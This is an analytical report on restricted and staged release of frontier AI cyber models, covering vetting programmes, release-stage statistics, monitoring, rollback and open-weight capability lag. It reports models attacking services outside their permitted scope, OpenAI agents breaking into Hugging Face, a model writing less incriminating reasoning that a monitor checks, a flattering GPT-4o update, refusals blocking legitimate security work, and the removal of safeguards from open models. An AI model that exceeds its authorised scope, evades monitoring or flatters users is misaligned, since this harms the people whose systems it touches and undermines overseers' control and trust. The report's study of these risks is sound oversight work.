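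On ExploitGym, a test of turning a specified flaw into a working attack, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% and its predecessor scored 32.1%. On RemoteExploitBench, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra with Daybreak Blue completed none because it refused them all. The second gap comes from those refusals, so it doesn't show how well Astra would have done if it had attempted the tasks.

OpenAI also tested whether GPT-6 Cyber stays within its permitted scope. Each test included a service that the model could attack but was not permitted to. GPT-6 Cyber attacked the service in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. When OpenAI added its deployment safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber never attacked the service, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026).

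If runs were independent, the older model would be more likely than not to break its limits at least once in 13 such runs, and the new one at least once in about 1,000. That is a big improvement, but a busy security team could reach 1,000 runs fairly quickly. The new model's training also included a simulation of the July break-in at Hugging Face. If that simulation resembled the test, the score may overstate how well the model behaves in unfamiliar situations. Astra, the model behind GPT-6 Cyber, often broke its limits in the UK AI Security Institute's simulation. Repeating that test with GPT-6 Cyber would be more convincing than another test designed by OpenAI.

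Outside users have had some success finding software flaws with OpenAI's models. OpenAI cites a November report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and CERT-EU, which protects EU institutions. The two organizations used models from OpenAI and other developers to review 27 software projects. Maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them, a very good rate for people used to sorting through false reports. The result doesn't show how much special access helped, because ordinary models can also find flaws.

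### Anthropic, Google and biology

In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, including large technology companies, before the public had anything comparable. IBTimes Australia describes Glasswing as giving vetted users capabilities that Anthropic's public models might block. Google has its own programme, Fairwind.

Anthropic could monitor a short list of well-known organisations more closely than OpenAI can monitor the "thousands" of security professionals it says take part in Daybreak. A large software company also has an obvious reason to look for flaws in its own products. But selection by the developer works badly for people it has never heard of, and many widely used programs depend on one or two volunteers. An open application process at least lets such volunteers request access.

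OpenAI has extended the idea to biology with GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research. Vetting is harder in biology than in cybersecurity. A penetration tester can show a contract in which a network's owner agrees to the attack, and the damage usually stays within that network, but nobody can give permission on behalf of everyone who might catch a dangerous virus. A developer therefore has to examine the laboratory, including its safety procedures and supervision, as well as the person. This favours established institutions even more than cybersecurity vetting does, but with better reason, because independent researchers rarely have a secure laboratory.

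### A verified name says little about intent

An identity check doesn't show what a user plans to do. In December 2025 two Americans who had worked in the cybersecurity industry, one of them as a ransomware negotiator, pleaded guilty in a case about ransomware attacks they had carried out. Both could probably have passed an identity check, and their jobs would have counted in their favour.

Vetting can still reduce the number of malicious users. As a hypothetical example, suppose 10,000 people apply and 100 of them mean harm. If OpenAI turns away 80 of those 100 and wrongly rejects 10% of the honest applicants, it admits 8,910 honest users and 20 malicious ones. The malicious share falls from 1% to about 0.2%, but OpenAI also excludes 990 honest people.

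The checks are much less effective if a rejected applicant can try again under another name. Somebody with five false identities and a 20% chance of passing with each would have about a 67% chance of getting through at least once. Identity checks therefore help mostly by making it difficult to try repeatedly or escape a ban. They may also deter professionals, who would lose their careers if OpenAI linked an attack to their real names.

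Account security deals with theft better than with sharing. A passkey protects against a stranger who has tricked a member into typing a password, but not against a member who logs in and lets a friend use the computer. Malicious software on that computer could also use the session after the member has logged in. OpenAI approves a company as a whole, and the company then has to give access only to the right employees. Limiting access to approved networks doesn't keep out an unauthorised person who is in the office.

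Monitoring has to catch what these checks miss, which is harder than on a consumer product because almost everything a penetration tester does looks like an attack. The useful signal is that a member is testing a system without permission, so members should have to register the systems they may test before they start, with some proof that the owner agrees. OpenAI already recommends that customers define the permitted systems and enforce those limits in software. It would be reasonable to make this a condition of access for specialist-tier members who test live targets.

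OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people have applied, how many it has rejected or how many members it has removed for abuse. The few available figures include "thousands" of participants and a June report by CyberMaterial that about 30 partners had access to an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber. Without figures on rejections and abuse, outsiders cannot tell whether the vetting is too loose or too strict.

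### Defenders left outside

A 17-year-old who finds flaws in open-source software cannot join Daybreak as an individual, however skilled they are. Someone without an accepted ID may also be unable to join. OpenAI is also tightening restrictions on high-risk organisations and countries. This makes sense where a government shelters hackers, but it also shuts out the people there who defend hospitals from them.

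In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for those who protect essential services in the United States and abroad. OpenAI has given cyber models to ENISA and to national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. Ukraine's digital ministry uses Daybreak to protect civilian systems. Poland's response team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software, and the fixes stopped attacks that the team had already observed.

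These benefits go mainly to agencies and essential services. Money helps a water company that couldn't otherwise afford access, but it doesn't help a freelance researcher in a restricted country whom OpenAI won't approve. The partner programme reaches more organisations, though only those that can pay a security firm and will let it into their systems.

Some researchers complain that Daybreak Blue leaves them worse off than attackers, who can download an open-weight model and strip out its refusals. The 2.0% completion rate supports their complaint for advanced work. OpenAI can reply that such work belongs in Daybreak Red, but this only helps people it admits to Red. A fairer arrangement would let a Blue member request one capability for one job, such as testing a particular server for a week, without qualifying for the specialist tier.

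### The power to decide who is trusted

Access to a better model can be a commercial advantage. If two security firms compete for a client and only one can use GPT-6 Cyber, that firm may find flaws the other misses. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in who gets access, because it sells security products under the Daybreak name and some applicants are potential competitors. There is no evidence that it has rejected a rival for that reason, but an applicant who suspected it would find it hard to confirm, because the published criteria leave so much to OpenAI's judgement.

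The main argument for letting the developer choose who gets access is that it knows the model best and can cut off access fastest. Governments sometimes help choose customers, as the US government did with GPT-5.6, but they also have favourites. An independent body could set the criteria and hear appeals while OpenAI kept the power to suspend an account in an emergency. Medicine works similarly, in that licensing boards decide who may practise but a pharmacist can still refuse a suspicious prescription.

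Even without such a body, OpenAI could give rejected applicants a reason and a date by which it will reconsider. It could also publish rejection rates by country and size of organisation. A criminal would learn very little from those figures, while a small security firm could find out whether firms like it are ever accepted.

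## Widening access in steps, and taking it back

In a staged release, the developer starts with a small group of users, decides whether to go on, and enlarges the group until anyone who signs up or pays can use the model. The early users mostly just get the model sooner, whereas members of a trusted access programme may keep a capability that the public never gets.

The delay helps because early users try things the developer's testers never thought of, and the developer can fix the faults they find while few people are exposed. Outsiders also get time to prepare, for example by fixing flaws in their software before criminals have a tool that finds them. When GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that it is still uncertain how a new model will behave after release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6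 Astra*.

These purposes call for stages of different lengths. Users of a busy product may find a common fault within hours, but retraining the model to remove it can take weeks. Preparation takes longer still. Project Zero, Google's security research team, normally gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details, and a hospital may need months more to install the fix.

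Staged release isn't always worth the trouble. If a model adds little to what people can already use, outsiders have little to prepare for. A developer would also learn nothing from a preview if its own tests reliably found every serious fault, but no developer has such tests yet.

### GPT-2 and its four sizes

The practice goes back to GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. GPT-2 could continue almost any passage in fluent English, and OpenAI worried that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It therefore published only the smallest version at first, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). A version with 355 million followed in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

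OpenAI staged the release by model version rather than by user, and anyone could download each version on the day it came out. After that, OpenAI could only withhold the next one.

Between releases, OpenAI looked at how easily different people could get coherent text from each model size and how much editing the text needed. It also considered how soon someone else would publish a similar model and searched for signs of misuse. A few universities and research groups got early access to the larger versions under agreements to study them.

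Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Most of the gain came with the 774-million version, released in August, which was a fair argument that releasing the full model added little risk. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company did not consider good enough to rely on alone. The company found people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but no strong evidence that anyone had used it that way.

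Many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. Some called the delay a publicity stunt, and others objected that they could not check results from a model they did not have. In August 2019 two recent graduates of Brown University published their own version of the full model, built with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. This made OpenAI's restriction largely ineffective for its last three months.

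GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, as the critics had said, but nobody could be sure of that in February, and delaying a text generator for nine months did very little harm. A better criticism is that OpenAI did not say in advance what finding would make it stop the release. Finding no misuse was also weak evidence that there was none, because competent propagandists don't reveal which software they use.

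### What a small preview can establish

Today a developer usually stages access to a hosted model, where it can count sessions and look for incidents. The 3/n limit for clean test tasks applies to clean sessions too. It assumes that sessions are independent and that each has the same small chance p of a serious incident, so the chance of seeing none in n sessions is (1 − p)^n. The limit is the p for which that chance is 5%:

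(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 10,000 clean sessions, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. At that rate, there would be about 30,000 incidents in 100 million sessions, which a popular product may reach within days.

The same formula gives a rule for how fast to widen access. If the next stage has g times as many sessions as the last one without incidents, the developer should be ready for up to about 3g incidents in it. Going from 10,000 sessions to 100,000 risks up to about 30 incidents, while going straight to 100 million risks up to about 30,000. A developer that grows tenfold at a time needs four steps to reach 100 million, and can stop at any of them.

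A developer learns less than this from a real preview because the sessions are not independent. Suppose 50 companies run 200 sessions each, for a total of 10,000. Staff at the same company tend to do similar work, so their sessions partly repeat one another. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of sessions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of sessions per company and ρ measures how alike a company's sessions are. If ρ is only 0.05, the 10,000 sessions provide as much information as about 910 independent ones, and the limit rises from 0.03% to 0.33%. If the developer's monitoring detects only half of the incidents, the limit doubles.

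No formula can correct for early users who differ from the people who will get access later. Vetted partners are mostly experts using the system for work, so they notice errors that a novice would believe. They also don't spend a weekend trying to break the safeguards, as an attacker would.

Astra's results show that good behaviour in one test may not carry over to another. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built "honeypot" tests that gave a model a nearly impossible task and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Yet in the UK AI Security Institute's simulation, Astra completed unauthorised attacks more often than Sol did. Both results may be correct, since the tests differed in their tasks and targets, and OpenAI had designed its own around a failure it already knew about.

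OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 ordinary coding tasks from inside the company, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Comparing two models on the same realistic tasks is more informative than counting one model's clean sessions. But the tasks came from OpenAI's staff, who are even less like the public than its security partners are.

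### GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026

Most of OpenAI's delay came before any customer had access to Astra. In early August, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cyberattacks, OpenAI promised to have government agencies and safety organisations test the model. It also delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards.

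On 1 September OpenAI said that these safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. On the company's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra itself refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that OpenAI declined to say when the broad release would come.

OpenAI then widened access quickly. On 3 September it released Astra to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak and promised access to paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days". 9to5Mac noted that GPT-5.6 had come out in a similar order. On 4 September OpenAI opened Astra to Business customers and to Pro subscribers, who pay $100 or $200 a month (Hall, 2026, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*). Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, began to get it within days, according to Digital Trends'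 *OpenAI’s most powerful AI model is now available*.

A day is long enough to notice that a service crashes, but far too short to find a rare fault, let alone repair one. Defenders could not have made much use of the head start either. OpenAI's decision of 1 September was in effect the decision to release Astra to the public, and the later steps mostly staggered when customers got access.

OpenAI also sorted those customers by how much they paid. Fewer people will pay $200 a month than $20, but those who do are no better vetted. Usage limits also reduced exposure. Engadget's *How to use GPT-6 Astra when it rolls out to you* gives OpenAI's estimate that a Plus subscriber could send between five and 45 messages in five hours from Work or Codex on their own computer.

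OpenAI gave Plus subscribers access to Astra only in Work and Codex, where it can act on files and operate software, and not in the ordinary chat window. OpenAI presumably had commercial or technical reasons for this. Releasing it in chat first would make more sense for safety, because a model that can only produce text does less damage when it goes wrong.

Free users and those on Go, the cheapest paid plan, were left out. Free users had not received GPT-5.6 Sol either. About a month after Sol's launch, OpenAI gave them a lighter model called Luna. This resembles the GPT-2 release in that the size of the model depended on the audience.

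### Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September to 13 October 2026

Google also began with defenders, giving Gemini 4 Argon to a set of trusted organisations through its Fairwind programme on 30 September. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* says that early access lets high-priority defenders, such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies, build better defences "before new threats arrive". Kanchwala's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* reports that the security firm Wiz used Argon to find a critical flaw in healthcare software that hospitals use worldwide.

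Google said it would first use the defenders' feedback to refine the safeguards. It would then give developers, companies and consumers the model "as soon as possible", starting with paid API customers and subscribers to AI Ultra, its most expensive plan. Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, wrote that this wider release depended on Google being convinced that the model was robust enough.

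*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the wider release 13 days later, on 13 October, giving access to developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers. Consumers needed a subscription to either AI Ultra or the $20 AI Pro plan. Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds Gemini 4 Argon To AI Mode* points out that the September plan had not included AI Pro. Free users still had no access, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*.

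Google gave defenders two weeks with Argon, which is a more serious stage than Astra's single day. But they received the model without its cyber guardrails, so that they could use its full abilities. They could find faults in the model, but they could not test how well the public version's cyber guardrails resisted attack or how often they blocked legitimate requests. Google had to rely on its internal and external red teams for that.

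Defenders also kept a head start after 13 October. As long as the guardrails hold, they can do work with Argon that a criminal with an ordinary subscription cannot. That difference in access probably matters more than the 13 days, which is very little time to find flaws and get the repairs installed.

According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google wrote in its model card that the red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds". In its 217-page safety report, Google could not rule out that Argon, without protections, was approaching the company's first critical levels for cyberattacks and for biological information, but it argued that the protections make the model safe to use. thezvi complained that he often could not tell what the report's scores meant.

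Outsiders had no chance to raise such complaints before the public got the model. Google published its safety post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), two hours after the launch announcement.

### Conditions that a model could fail

A release stage protects people only if the developer might decide not to continue to the next one. Both companies stated conditions for continuing, but few of those conditions could have prevented the next step.

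| Step | Stated condition | Could the model have failed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Astra: internal work after 7 August | Stricter security controls | Yes, and OpenAI paused work that did not meet them |
| Astra: Daybreak organisations, 3 September | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | Yes, but OpenAI judged the result and announced no pass mark |
| Astra: Business and Pro, 4 September | None announced for this step | No |
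| Astra: Plus, within days | None announced for this step | No |
| Argon: Fairwind defenders, 30 September | Partners that Google trusts | A partner could, but this did not test the model |
| Argon: paying users, 13 October | Safeguards refined with early feedback, and red-team results above Google's thresholds | Yes, but Google set the thresholds and judged the result |

Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said in July that if a model reached a critical level without appropriate protections, "we would not be launching", according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). This more general condition could stop a launch, at least in principle. The same article reports that Google's framework treats access for trusted partners as a "low-risk" restricted release rather than a public deployment, which makes the first stage easier to start.

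In thezvi's view, judgements of this kind work in a company with a strong safety culture and fail completely in one that only wants to look careful. He finds the large developers' practical decisions reasonable so far, but observes that "no one is willing to commit to anything".

A firm commitment can be simple. OpenAI could have said that Astra would stay with the Daybreak organisations until it had completed 100,000 sessions with tools, and that one confirmed attack beyond a customer's permission would stop the rollout. If no such attack occurred in those sessions, the true rate would probably be below three in 100,000, and a next stage ten times as large would risk up to about 30 attacks. OpenAI might reasonably choose other numbers, but it should set them before the stage begins, as with limits for safeguard tests, and publish them.

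### Monitoring, bans and rollback

A developer has several ways to take back access to a public model without switching it off. The mildest is to stop a single task. For Astra, OpenAI monitors all external use that involves tools, with classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions. If the classifiers flag an action that looks unauthorised, OpenAI may ask a ChatGPT or Codex user to review it, but it stops API tasks outright. Stopping the task is safer, because users of coding agents approve nearly every prompt they see, so their review may not stop many unauthorised actions.

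OpenAI hopes that future models will behave so well that this monitoring never has to intervene. But if the monitor never raises an alarm, either the models are behaving well or the monitor may be broken. Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating things in its reasoning, which is one of the things the monitor checks. OpenAI would need to plant known violations from time to time to check that the monitor still catches them.

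A developer can also restrict an account without closing it. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it considers higher risk, so a customer under suspicion can keep using the model for ordinary work. This is kinder to customers the company has misjudged, although they may never learn why the model refuses more of their requests. Google lists account enforcement among its protections for Argon. In its *AI Responsibility Update* (2026), Google says it looks for misuse with automated systems and human reviewers, and also draws on usage logs, user feedback, social media and trusted partners.

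Banning users does not fix a fault in the model, so the developer has to change the model or go back to an earlier one. An update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 made the model flatter users and agree with almost anything they said. OpenAI began rolling the update back three days later and finished about a day after that.

OpenAI had first tried that update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway. The preview measured whether people enjoyed the answers, and flattery makes people enjoy them more, so running more sessions would have made OpenAI more confident in the same mistaken decision.

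The number of incidents before a rollback is roughly

incidents = sessions per day × rate of incidents × days until the fault is gone.

If a model handles 10 million sessions a day and one in every 100,000 leads to an incident, four days of use before a rollback would produce 400 incidents. If only 1% of users had the model, there would be four. Combining a small stage with a fast rollback therefore limits incidents more than either does alone. But four incidents are easier to overlook than 400, so the developer has to watch a small group more closely than a large one.

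Going back to an older model can bring back old faults. Sol is less capable at hacking than Astra, but it was much easier to jailbreak and did far worse in OpenAI's honeypot tests. A developer that finds a dangerous fault in Astra might do better to switch off Astra's tools than to move everyone back to Sol.

### What withdrawal costs, and the pressure to widen

A rollback is hardest on people who depend on the model. A company may have built a product on the API and tested its instructions on only one version. An agent may be halfway through a long job, with some files changed and others not. Anthropic's customers went 19 days without Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026.

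Withdrawing a model can also be a personal loss for some users. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many people protested that they had lost a companion. OpenAI restored the old model for paying users within days. The removal was an ordinary product change, not a safety measure, but a company that reverses such a change so quickly will find it harder to keep a model withdrawn over a safety fault that its customers cannot see.

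Developers can make withdrawing a model less disruptive by keeping the previous model running during each stage, saving an agent's unfinished work when they stop it, and advising customers not to rely on a new model for anything urgent during its first weeks. Google's launch discount on Argon instead encourages companies to build on the model in those weeks, when Google has the least experience of how it behaves. API customers pay half the normal price until 30 November, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*.

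Google held Gemini 4 Argon back from the public, partly over possible misuse, according to *Google Begins Gemini 4 Argon Rollout With Access Limited To Paying Users* (2026). It did so even though its flagship was months late and it had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic, as Khaleej Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026) reported.

Paying users complained when OpenAI released Astra only to Daybreak organisations, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised for a "messy" rollout. The company reset people's usage limits as compensation, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*. Pro subscribers got access the day after the launch. Erard (2026), in *OpenAI abre GPT-6 Astra a más usuarios de ChatGPT*, links this to the criticism, but OpenAI had already promised access within days, so the complaints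 may have changed only the timing.

A company that apologizes for making customers wait one day will find it harder to ask them to wait a month next time. Many people want access and know what they are missing, while the people a longer stage would protect usually don't know that it would, and many of them aren't customers. A company that intends to extend stages when necessary should therefore tell subscribers before launch that the wait may grow, and give the power to extend it to someone who isn't responsible for sales.

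## Open weights and how long a restriction lasts

A developer can roll back a hosted model because it stays on the developer's servers. Publishing the weights permanently removes that option, so publication needs a separate decision, even if the same model is already on sale. Users can then remove the safeguards and run the model without being monitored, and a safer version published later does not replace the copies they already have.

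Safeguards on open models are often weak even before anyone tampers with them. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading Chinese models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, on cyberattacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but testers got past the refusals just by repeating the request a few times, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that hackers on Russian-language forums were soon discussing how easy GLM-5.2 was to jailbreak.

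### Testing the model an attacker could make

Attackers can alter an open model, so its refusal rate before release is a poor measure of the danger. A developer needs to know what a capable attacker could turn the model into. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate this for gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025. They imagined an attacker who had technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time but lacked the means to build such a model from scratch.

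The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero with no loss of general ability. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They judged its absolute danger by comparing it with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High in both fields. They judged its marginal risk by comparing it with the open models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

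In biology, the altered model did much better than the original, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser.

Extra training barely improved gpt-oss's hacking. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed a simulated network attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of professional-level hacking challenges. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching source code in private, but would probably get caught making them on a live system.

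OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in either field even after this training, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Another open model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests, so OpenAI published the weights.

Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what those models could already do. But they also used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so a determined attacker might do better than they did. They also warned that a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level even if each step looks harmless.

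OpenAI's finding that extra training hardly helped with hacking may not hold for newer models. Z.ai states in its model card for *GLM-5.3* (2026) that the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public. Further training alone raised the score on ExploitBench, the test of turning known browser flaws into attacks, from 24.4% to 54.4%, and Z.ai says the model's cyber ability grew faster than expected. Few criminals could match Z.ai's training effort, but a government might be able to.

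### What developers of open models published in 2026

The GLM-5.3 model card lists many coding and cybersecurity scores, but no test of a version altered for misuse. However, when Z.ai launched the model on its own servers on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation. Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, three days earlier than promised, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

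Two government bodies, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined Kimi K3, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot. They did so shortly before Moonshot published the weights in July, and found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Their published results cover the model as Moonshot served it, so they do not show what an attacker could do with a modified version.

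Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic altered GLM-5.3 and weakened its refusals while keeping most of the model's normal abilities. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but its finding agrees with what OpenAI learned from its own model. The news came five weeks after the weights became public, too late to affect the decision to release them.

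### How far open models lag

A company's restriction on a closed model keeps an ability from attackers only until somebody publishes an open model with the same ability. Several groups have estimated how long that takes.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capabilities | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capabilities | About 4 months |
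| AISI, July 2026 | Short cybersecurity tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | Up to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index. Its May figure is the average gap since January 2026, which was eight points. Epoch AI compares this to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The same number of points can mean four months or eight, depending on when the leading companies made a large advance.

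Interconnects, an AI newsletter, points out that the index may also misjudge how useful a model is in practice, because Epoch AI tests models in a simple standard set-up and not with the coding tools their developers trained them to use. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark suspects that open models handle unfamiliar work less well than their scores suggest (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*).

AISI found that the cyber gap, which was between six and ten months in 2025, had narrowed. It considers its network results weaker evidence than its short-task results because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It warned that the figures did not show whether open models would match the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

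By late summer, open-weight models had partly caught up with the best American models on cyberattack tests. Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, although it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced full working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 56. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to its first partners only in April. However, a single test can overstate a model's ability, and Epoch AI's October estimate, listed in *Open-weight models*, still puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cybersecurity overall.

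### What four to seven months buy in cybersecurity

Mozilla used its early access to Mythos Preview to fix 271 flaws that the model had found in a single release of the Firefox browser, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months.

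Mozilla argues that making software flaws easier to find favours defenders in the long run. Attackers used to gain an advantage by searching for months for one flaw that defenders had missed. That advantage shrinks if defenders can find every flaw a person could. This is plausible only if defenders repeat the search as the code changes and the models improve.

A fix also protects nobody until people install it. Let H be the head start in days, d the days until a fix is ready, and h the days it takes for half of the remaining machines to install it. By the time a comparable open model arrives, the share of machines with the fix is

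share protected = 1 − 2^(−(H − d)/h).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a restriction gives defenders a head start of four months (120 days) and a fix takes 60 days to produce, leaving 60 days to install it. If half of the remaining unpatched browsers update each week, 99.7% are patched in time. If hospital systems take 90 days to get halfway, only 37% are. Extending the head start to seven months would raise the hospitals' share to 69%, while halving their installation time instead would raise it to 60%. Software that updates slowly therefore gains most from a longer restriction, but faster installation can help almost as much.

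Publishing a fix creates a danger because attackers can study the changed code to find the flaw. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview built eight working attacks from 18 recent Firefox fixes. It also built eight from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, without the source code.

By October an open model, GLM-5.3, could do similar work. Epoch AI gave it the public changes to Firefox's code that had not yet reached users, and it built attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October for about $1,000 each. iXBT's *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) adds that each attack took 12 to 48 hours to build and could steal files from anyone who opened a malicious page. Every attack also relied on an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after Epoch AI warned it. The same method failed against Chrome despite about $100,000 of computing,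 so well-protected software can still resist such attacks.

Mozilla keeps its reports on fixed security bugs private until most users have updated, according to its *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q3* (2025). This secrecy helps less when a model can work out the flaw from the code. Epoch AI recommends that software makers shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, and avoid fixing several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them.

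### Why a head start helps less in biology

In any field, delaying a dangerous ability by four months avoids four months of the harm it would cause. In cybersecurity, the delay also reduces later harm, because flaws fixed in the meantime stay fixed. Biology has no equivalent of a software update, and even the fastest COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year to reach the public, longer than any of the lags in the table.

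Governments could use the time to stockpile masks, expand wastewater monitoring and make companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders. But they can do all of that without the new model, whereas Mozilla needed Mythos Preview to find its 271 flaws. Giving trusted biologists a model early is therefore less useful for defence than giving it to software makers.

The cyber lag may not apply to biology, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) cautions against drawing that conclusion from its figures. The altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests less than four months after o3 came out, which suggests that the lag in biology is no longer than elsewhere. By the end of 2025, according to AISI, the best models outperformed PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. If one developer then publishes the weights of a model that can guide a novice through making a weapon,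 every other company's restriction loses most of its value, and defenders will have gained little from the wait. The case for never publishing such weights is much stronger than the case for delaying them.

### Is it worth restricting closed models?

Critics of restrictions can argue that they hinder honest users immediately but only delay attackers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

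Open weights have other benefits that a hosted model cannot fully provide. A clinic can run an open-weight model without sending patients' records to anyone. A business can rely on one without fearing that the developer will change or retire it. A security researcher whom OpenAI has refused access to Daybreak can still download one. Some safety research, including part of AISI's, needs the weights. Competition also lowers prices. A long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

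A temporary restriction can still be useful, even though these are good reasons to publish most models. Each new closed model gives defenders with early access another head start. If criminals always trail by four to seven months, those defenders can always be the first to search for flaws with a better tool. Restricting access might also lengthen the lag if some developers improve rival models by copying the answers of closed ones. The Center for AI Safety reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba of trying to extract Claude's abilities through almost 29 million exchanges. The accusation comes from a competitor, and nobody has measured how much such copying shortens the lag.

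The delay is also longer for a non-specialist who wants to run a model at home. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, so its weights fill roughly 750 gigabytes at one byte each, far more than an ordinary computer's memory can hold. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with the frontier within a year. But people can rent a larger model cheaply. Anthropic's researchers used Z.ai's smaller GLM-5.3-Flash to combine two publicly known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into a working attack. This cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices and took 20 minutes of human attention.

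The blogger jyn argued in September that restricted programmes such as Project Glasswing and Daybreak were running out of time, and that the hard part was now getting fixes installed. If jyn is right, companies should use the months they gain by restricting access to help slow organisations update, as well as to find more flaws.

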